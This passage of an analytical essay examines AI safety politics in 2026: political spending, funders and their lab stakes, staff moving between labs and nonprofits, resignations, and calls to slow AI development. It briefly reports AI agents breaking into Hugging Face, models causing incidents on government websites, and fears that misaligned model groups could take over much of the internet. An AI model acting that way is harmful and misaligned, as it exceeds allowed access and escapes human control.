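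Spending on the other side can reassure candidates. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began donating because politicians might feel they couldn't speak against a "deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity." Other donors gave her similar reasons. Their money can serve this purpose even in a losing race, as long as it persuades candidates that they will have help if they are attacked. Bores's defeat makes that promise of help less reassuring, since he had more help than any other candidate could expect.

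Either effect is hard to measure because politicians rarely admit dropping a bill out of fear. The clearest sign of deterrence is one source's suspicion about Governor Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act. But Illinois legislators passed their audit law while the same super PAC was attacking Bores.

Leading the Future also became more cautious. It spent little on close races in the fall, and in October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The group finished the election with just over $20 million and says it is planning for 2028. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear it less, and he thinks a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act could pass in early 2027.

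On December 1, Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that voters had backed AI rules in the midterms and that her party couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). But she had introduced her bill in July, when Leading the Future still looked formidable, so it hadn't silenced her. New sponsors would be better evidence that fear of the group has faded. Republican sponsors would be the strongest evidence, because most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost their races anyway.

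## Do outside groups depend on the labs for money and staff?

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action complicate any comparison of the policy influence of labs and outside groups. If a group wins with money earned by building frontier models, its victory doesn't show what people can achieve by declining to build them. Some of that money would not exist if every safety-minded engineer and investor had stayed away from the labs.

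Until 2025, most of the outside groups' money probably came from fortunes made in social media, internet calls and cryptocurrency. From 2027 on, much more of it will likely come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Who pays for AI safety work?

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to give wherever their money will do the most good. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and bringing new people into the field. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

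The table uses rougher estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum. The bulletin counts Coefficient's grants a little differently.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna: Facebook, and possibly an early stake in Anthropic |
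| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn: Skype, cryptocurrency and AI companies |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt: Google |

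Some of this money may be counted twice, because funders also give to each other. By these estimates, Coefficient supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth comes directly from a lab, gave nothing that year but may supply about a seventh of the 2026 total.

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook (Coacci 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). Facebook's parent company, Meta, now trains frontier models, but he was a billionaire long before it did. His philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* So his philanthropy, the biggest source of money for outside groups, would exist even if everyone worried about AI had avoided the labs.

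It might be a smaller source, though, because Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors. He and his wife, Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a *New York Times* story excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Bass (2026), a critic of the AI safety movement, claims that it is the couple's own foundation, Good Ventures, and that the stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Those figures are unconfirmed, but if Bass is right, the foundation behind most AI safety grants has most of its wealth in a single lab.

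The Future of Life Institute has a more independent source of money. Most of its endowment came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who in 2021 gave it cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million. But Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, has suggested that its approach resembles his own strategy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

### Why Tallinn invests in companies he worries about

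Tallinn helped create Skype and later became one of Anthropic's first investors. Critics often ask why somebody who fears AI would help pay for it. He answers that Anthropic would have found venture capital without him, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He also argues that he can give away more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed most if AI advances quickly. Shares in AI companies should gain most in that case, which would give him more to donate.

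Tallinn concedes that the criticism is fair if one considers the effect of everyone like him following the same policy. A single investor who refuses changes little. If all the safety-minded investors and engineers had refused to fund or join Anthropic, it might have struggled to get started, although he doubts even that. He thinks it plausible that investors known for caring about safety helped the company recruit its first staff.

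Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and worried that owning shares would bias him in its favor. Tallinn says he also worried about the signal, but he isn't convinced that the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. He also admits that shares in private companies are hard to sell, so he may not be able to turn his into grants in time if dangerous AI arrives very soon.

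His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, committees that could veto it, and off-switches. Any of these could reduce the value of a lab's shares, so his giving doesn't look designed to protect his investment.

### What Anthropic's public offering could add

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its 5,300 employees' share donations.

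Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Many of the donors may prefer global health or animal welfare, and some may give much less than people expect. But 1% of the founders' pledge would be about as much as Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026, so even a modest interest could make Anthropic's founders and staff the field's main funders.

The money will not arrive at once, because many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Charities linked to effective altruism have also lost a newly rich donor before. Several had counted on grants from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and some had to return money they had already received. FTX had bought $500 million of Anthropic shares, which its administrators sold for $884 million to repay customers (Fortune, 2025).

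Donations from Anthropic staff should be safer, since the donors earned their shares legitimately. The remaining danger is a fall in the share price, which could follow a safety scandal or a strict new law. A group that relied on these gifts would then lose income, so it would have a financial reason to hope that neither happened.

### Who moves between the labs and the outside groups?

People move between outside groups and the labs in both directions, often more than once. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and now works at Anthropic. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. He led work on the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety policy, which dropped the commitment to pause and was one of the changes that outside groups criticized most.

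Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years, to help design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains his decision. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed the essay to both organizations' communications staff before publishing it. Showing an employer a draft is ordinary courtesy, but it is also a small example of how such ties might make people more careful about what they publish.

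Joe Benton moved from Anthropic to METR. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, leads Resolution, a new research organization that received $160 million from Coefficient, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Coefficient also wants more lab employees to start their own projects and has set up a program to find them. Outside groups would lack some of their best-informed staff if nobody who cared about safety had ever worked at a lab. Fellowships in government, such as Horizon's, and university research also train people, but neither offers daily experience with unreleased models.

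The labs and outside groups also overlap socially. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer warns of groupthink as well as conflicts of interest. If donors, evaluators and lab staff all learned to think about AI in the same community, they may miss the same dangers even without pressure from one another.

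### Do these ties soften criticism?

The best-documented case is METR, which has admitted that its need for good relations with labs affected what it published. It needed those relations to get access to models, though, and it is stricter than most groups about money. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The policy, as METR described it, doesn't mention foundations that own shares in labs, but METR said its practice had generally been much stricter than the policy.

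Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs and recently received $68 million from Coefficient. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from lab employees when Transformer checked in March 2026. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company's work.

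Donors can also influence criticism by funding the politer groups, without asking anyone to be quiet. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says that Coefficient doesn't fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Coefficient might instead think that street protests don't work, or that they would make AI safety look extreme. Any of these reasons would explain the refusal, so the refusal alone can't show which is right.

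### Why did the Center for AI Policy run out of money?

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) is a useful test case because it asked for much more than most labs wanted and then lost its funding. It started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience and never had more than ten full-time employees. Its model law would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and created a government office that could block a model if the audit was inadequate.

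In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), announced that the group would close unless it raised more money within 30 days. Traditional donors had declined to keep it going, which he blamed on a wider tendency to spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. He wrote that his staff had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years, and that three offices had accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills. None of those bills passed, and the claim about the edits is hard to check because he didn't name the offices.

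A former employee wrote in *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* that CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members after disagreements about its direction. Several people who knew the funders told the writer that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

The writer still thought donors were biased against advocacy, estimating that it received less than 3% of AI safety funding. The major funders also employed about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. Clumsy lobbying can turn one political party against an issue, while failed research only wastes money. Tax law also made it harder to fund lobbying groups like CAIP, since gifts to them aren't deductible and many foundations can't make them.

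Neither account contains a claim that donors abandoned CAIP to protect a lab. Tallinn's fund had supported it more than once, although he had invested in Anthropic and CAIP wanted the government to be able to block Anthropic's models. So the case is good evidence that a few donors decide which groups survive, but not that lab wealth silences critics. CAIP closed about a year before the FRONTIER Act proposed a similar combination of private audits and government power to block a model. CAIP's contacts in Congress might have been useful by then.

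### Are the groups a front for Anthropic?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He called the company "principally responsible" for the rush of state regulation. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

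A few weeks later Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of nonprofits, Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of organizations and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister" and said most people worried about jobs, cheating and bias rather than the dangers the billionaires talked about.

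Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors pay for much of the field, and Coefficient has said much the same about itself. Sacks's conclusion about public opinion is weaker. Concern about AI in Pew's polls stayed flat after the summer of 2023, while Coefficient's spending on AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025.

The charge came back in September 2026, when Amodei was calling for a slowdown and outside evaluators. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported on the shared backers of organizations that warn about AI. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* listed the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute among "front groups." Bass went further and said METR was on Anthropic's payroll, but METR's policy is to refuse company money.

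Bass has a better argument about incentives. If Congress requires outside evaluations, as Anthropic has proposed, evaluators will get more work and more power. If their donors hold Anthropic shares, the company's success will also fund their growth. These incentives are a reason to check an evaluator's findings carefully and to disclose who funds it, but they don't show that any finding was wrong.

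Secrecy makes such charges easier to believe. Moskovitz's spokesman could have named the nonprofit that holds the Anthropic stake but did not. In 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticized Public First Action for not naming donors other than Anthropic.

### What did OpenAI want from its subpoenas?

OpenAI suspected small nonprofits of serving a rival, Elon Musk, who owns xAI and was suing OpenAI over its restructuring. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, but OpenAI also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*.

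Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He wrote that OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. He said he would have answered "man I wish" if the company had just asked whether Musk funded him.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to align it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode answered that Musk didn't fund it and that it would therefore not hand over any documents. Calvin said that OpenAI had not responded by October.

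A company in a lawsuit may reasonably ask whether its opponent is funding a group that files a brief against it, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. OpenAI also offered little evidence of such funding. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and warned the company against becoming a frightening power. Encode had three full-time employees, so even a routine subpoena took up time that it needed for the bill.

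### When the groups opposed Anthropic

Outside groups have opposed Anthropic on questions that matter to the company, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they are a front for it. In California, nonprofits sponsored SB 1047 and Anthropic got parts of it weakened. This also undercuts Sacks's claim that the company was mainly responsible for state regulation. In September 2026, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed the letter demanding that states remain free to go further than federal rules, while Anthropic was willing to give up much of that freedom. Mowshowitz recounts that when Anthropic's draft bill leaked, the argument became public enough that Amodei answered Calvin directly.

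Some of the criticism comes from people with close financial ties to Anthropic. Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and examined how Anthropic's money might compromise nonprofits. Just before the listing, Moskovitz said that he had invested "to promote safety, not racing," and that Anthropic should slow down. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a bitter split between the company and the movement that had helped create it.

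These disputes show that Anthropic does not control the groups, but they don't rule out a milder influence. Most of the disputes happened before Anthropic's employees could give away much of their wealth. The Future of Life Institute, one of the company's harshest critics, had an endowment mostly from cryptocurrency. Groups without an endowment will have to decide in 2027 whether to accept gifts from Anthropic staff, and those that refuse may have to compete for researchers with groups that accept.

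## What does a researcher or company lose by leaving the frontier?

People debating whether to leave the frontier often mix up three cases. A nonprofit that never built a frontier model has no inside access to lose, so its record doesn't show what happens to people who give up that access. A researcher who resigns from a lab loses a salary, shares and access to unreleased models, while the lab continues its work. A developer that stopped building frontier models would lose its revenue and its place among the leaders. No leading developer has stopped permanently, so the evidence on that case is indirect.

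### Did Geoffrey Hinton need to resign?

Hinton left Google in May 2023 after about ten years there, and told the *New York Times* that he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. His resignation made headlines around the world, but he had earned his scientific standing long before. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks.

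Bengio began warning the public at about the same time as Hinton but had no lab job to leave. He went on to chair the international science report and help write the EU's Code of Practice, and Hinton has held no policy role as influential as these. Leaving Google probably won Hinton a larger audience for a while, and nobody could accuse him of protecting his employer. But Bengio, an equally distinguished scientist, gained influence without having to resign. Both men supported SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

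### Daniel Kokotajlo and "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI until he left in April 2024, no longer trusting the company to act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let them keep their shares. His refusal helped change the company's policy, which few outside critics can claim to have done.

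A year later he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research. In one of its two endings, the companies lose control of their AI and humanity dies. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, but it had no obvious effect on his party's policy. Republicans in Congress were then trying to ban state AI laws for ten years.

Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI probably increased the scenario's audience more than it improved its quality. In 2021, before he joined the company, he published a forecast of AI's progress through 2026 that turned out to be fairly accurate, but few people outside a small online community noticed it at the time. The wider attention came after he had worked at OpenAI and left.

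### Why did Jacob Coxon's resignation reach the Senate?

Coxon was 27 and almost unknown when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and the post drew more than 100 million views within days. *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) recounts that he left two months before his shares would have vested. Coxon wrote, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation."

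Two days later, Semafor's sources named the resignation as a main motive for the Senate's AI safety bill. But the bill was reportedly almost ready by then, and senators rarely write a complicated bill that fast, so the resignation more likely revived or sped up existing work than prompted a new bill. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) says that it "reignited" the push for a law.

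Coxon's timing was also unusually good. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Senator Josh Hawley was preparing to investigate. LaCasse reports that on September 9, OpenAI emailed congressional offices and urged them to pass a safety law. That same week, Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing, including SB 813, which covers independent verifiers. Coxon can't take credit for these bills, though people might credit him based on the dates alone, because the legislature had already passed both.

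Leaving a lab doesn't by itself explain the reaction to Coxon's resignation. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, and his exit drew far less attention, though he shared many of Coxon's fears and had worked more directly on safety. Benton wrote that he had planned to explain his decision at some point and did so that week because Coxon had resigned.

Coxon's time inside the labs mattered more for one claim. Outsiders had warned about extinction for years, but he could say that people building AI earnestly believed it might kill everyone. Some of the best support for this claim came from people who had stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, put the risk above 10% within the next decade, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Hopkins (2026) reports in *An Anthropic Researcher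 Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* that Samuel Marks, who works on oversight at the company, also backed Coxon.

Being an insider and giving up the shares made Coxon believable, but senators probably responded because of the timing. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticized its safety culture, no lab's agents had yet attacked another company, and no comparable negotiations followed.

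Coxon influenced the agenda rather than the text of a law. The Senate talks stalled within three weeks, but outside groups used his warning. The coalition letter that ARI (2026) published on September 16 cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's incidents as reasons for binding rules. A former employee can supply evidence that a nonprofit lacks, and the nonprofit usually knows better how to turn that evidence into a specific demand.

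Former employees also become targets of public attacks. After the resignation, social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sees signs that industry insiders and political groups were promoting these attacks. Johnston has a stake in the dispute because he runs the Midas Project, which campaigns against several of the companies.

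### Should safety-minded staff quit?

On October 8, Bengio asked lab employees who prioritize safety to leave. He argued that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He rejected both the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China does and each company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. Two weeks earlier, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that the companies admit the risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

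Bengio thinks he once played down the dangers so that he could keep doing work he loved, and he wrote from that experience. He was also recruiting, since his letter eventually asks readers to consider organizations like LawZero, his own nonprofit, which needs skilled researchers.

The main counterarguments address a broader position called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, defines it as quitting a reckless AI company immediately and then explaining one's concerns to the media and governments. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027" with Kokotajlo, opposes SURA. He wants to keep open the option for careful companies to build powerful AI as quickly as possible, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to overtake them.

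Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that safety measures take money and time, so a company needs a lead over its rivals to adopt them. He says that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take greater risks. An AI company sponsored the post, though he describes his views as independent.

Buterin replies that the careful companies' plan is in practice much the same as a nationalist plan to win the race, because in both a small group trusts itself to get there first. He isn't neutral either, since his cryptocurrency gift provided most of the Future of Life Institute's endowment.

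Decker's argument fits a company better than an employee, because a lab doesn't lose its lead when one researcher quits. The usual argument for individuals to stay is that somebody less careful would take the job, and Benton says that many safety researchers at the labs feel caught this way. That is a good reason to stay for people with the authority to delay an unsafe release. It is much weaker for someone in Coxon's position, because Anthropic could replace him on the pretraining team, but the new hire wouldn't undo his warning.

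Researchers who leave a lab can sometimes still see frontier work. In September, Amodei named METR, which Benton was about to join, as an example of an evaluator that should have employee-like access to the labs. If the arrangement lasts, Benton may see much of what he could see before without depending on Anthropic for his salary. Coxon has no such arrangement, so his knowledge of the labs will go out of date within months.

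### What employees who stayed asked for

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of frontier companies signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on July 28, and later 1,171. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and says competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

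A letter from AI staff asked the US to make slowing AI development possible, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

This support made the letter hard to dismiss as the work of a few unhappy employees. It also meant that signing carried little risk, since employees rarely endanger their careers by agreeing with their chief executive. Some of the personal comments published with the letter go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down.

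The White House has since moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step toward international coordination that would not control how fast anyone builds AI. The letter may have helped, but the Hugging Face break-in gave both governments a more obvious reason to set one up.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his own call to slow the improvement of AI models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned models might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. Amodei didn't give Coxon's resignation as a reason, although it may have affected when he published.

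Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. No outside group has gotten such a response. The 2023 pause letter called for something stricter, but Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time.

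His November essay turned the call into a proposal for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts this wait at 60 to 90 days. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already had a 14-day version and had delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. The company has accepted some burden, but much less than it wants the law to impose on everyone.

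On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Demis Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control. These executives agreed that somebody should set limits, but they did not all endorse the same plan.

### Do critics think the warnings are self-serving?

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture" and argued that large labs could afford its fixed costs while companies with small custom models couldn't. His objection depends on which companies a law would cover. The state laws already exempt smaller companies from their main duties, and a federal law could do the same. Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic."

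A better version of the objection is that a slowdown that applies to everyone might preserve the current ranking, and Karpf noted that Anthropic was near the top. Amodei can be sincere about the danger and still prefer a solution that suits his company.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) gives good reasons to reject the cruder theory that companies invented the danger to sell products or capture regulators. The lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Unaffiliated experts are worried too, and Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. This evidence supports the labs' honesty, but it also suggests that people can give the warning without running a lab.

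Running a frontier AI company can make its leader's warnings less credible. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers were tired of executives who alternately promised prosperity and predicted doom. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary." Officials were also angry that Amodei had attended a White House gathering in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had caused safety incidents on government websites. Anthropic says it briefed the government once it had finished its reviews. A nonprofit without models would have no such incidents of its own to disclose.

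Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. He can point to one result, the White House accord of September 29, which he notes recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. His essay had come out 17 days earlier, so it may have influenced the accord, but the Hugging Face incident had already made outside checks an obvious thing to demand.

### What would happen if a developer stopped?

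The nearest precedent may be Inflection AI. In July 2023 it was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing at the frontier. It has had little visible role in federal AI policy since, and was not among the companies in the 2026 accord. Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, still gets attention for his views on AI regulation.

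This suggests that a company loses its seat at meetings of developers when it stops being one. But Inflection left for commercial reasons and lost most of its staff at the same time. A leading lab that stopped because it thought its next model was too dangerous would keep its researchers and test results, at least at first. Its warning would be more believable than Coxon's because it would be giving up enormous revenue. Governments might listen closely for a few months. If rivals kept going, though, the lab's knowledge would become outdated and its money would dwindle.

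VandeHei and Allen report that some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already want to stop training new models. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't test that promise in advance, and a six-week delay is too short to show how officials would react to a real stop.

### When is building worth it for policy?

A small model can help to separate the disagreements:

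**Net gain = (influence added × net share used for stronger rules) − credibility lost**

Influence added is the extra influence people get from building frontier models, compared with working in an outside group. The net share is the fraction of that influence they use to strengthen rules, minus the fraction they use to weaken them. A company that uses 80% of its influence to strengthen rules and 20% to weaken them has a net share of 0.6. The share is negative if the company mostly weakens rules. Credibility lost is the influence people lose because others suspect their motives, measured in the same units as influence added. The numbers below are invented.

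| Company | Influence added | Net share | Credibility lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly strengthens rules | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Strengthens them slightly more than it weakens them | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weakens them slightly more than it strengthens them | 10 | −0.2 | 2 | −4 |
| Mostly strengthens rules, but few people trust it | 10 | 0.6 | 7 | −1 |
| Has twice the influence and weakens rules slightly | 20 | −0.2 | 2 | −6 |

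The company in the second row has no net effect, because the good its lobbying does beyond the harm only makes up for lost trust. The last row shows that commercial success can make the outcome worse if the company uses most of its added influence in the wrong direction.

People who accept this model can still disagree about every number in it. Anthropic helped loosen SB 1047 and later supported audits in Illinois, so its net share has probably varied by bill. Its draft federal bill is harder to score because it would have added some federal rules and removed some state ones. The model also leaves out any harm from speeding up AI.

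Researchers can use the same reasoning to decide whether to stay. Coxon had almost no say over Anthropic's lobbying, so he lost little policy influence by leaving and briefly gained a great deal. Hubinger leads a research team and can speak publicly as a current employee, so he would lose more by leaving.

A second safety-minded developer would usually add less influence than the first. Once Anthropic has told legislators that large labs can tolerate audits, another company that says so mostly repeats the point. Suppose the first developer adds 10 units of influence and the second adds 4, with a net share of 0.6 and a credibility loss of 2 for each. The first then gains a net 4 units and the second gains 0.4. If the net share fell to 0.5, the first would still gain 3 and the second would gain nothing. A second developer might be more valuable as a backup if the first stopped supporting strong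 rules, although the same commercial pressures could change both companies' positions.

With agreements to slow down, however, the second and third companies to join may add more than the first, because one company's willingness to slow is worth little until its rivals agree. Persuading an existing company such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind to join would bring the same benefit as a new company joining, without adding another competitor, and outside groups can try to do that too.
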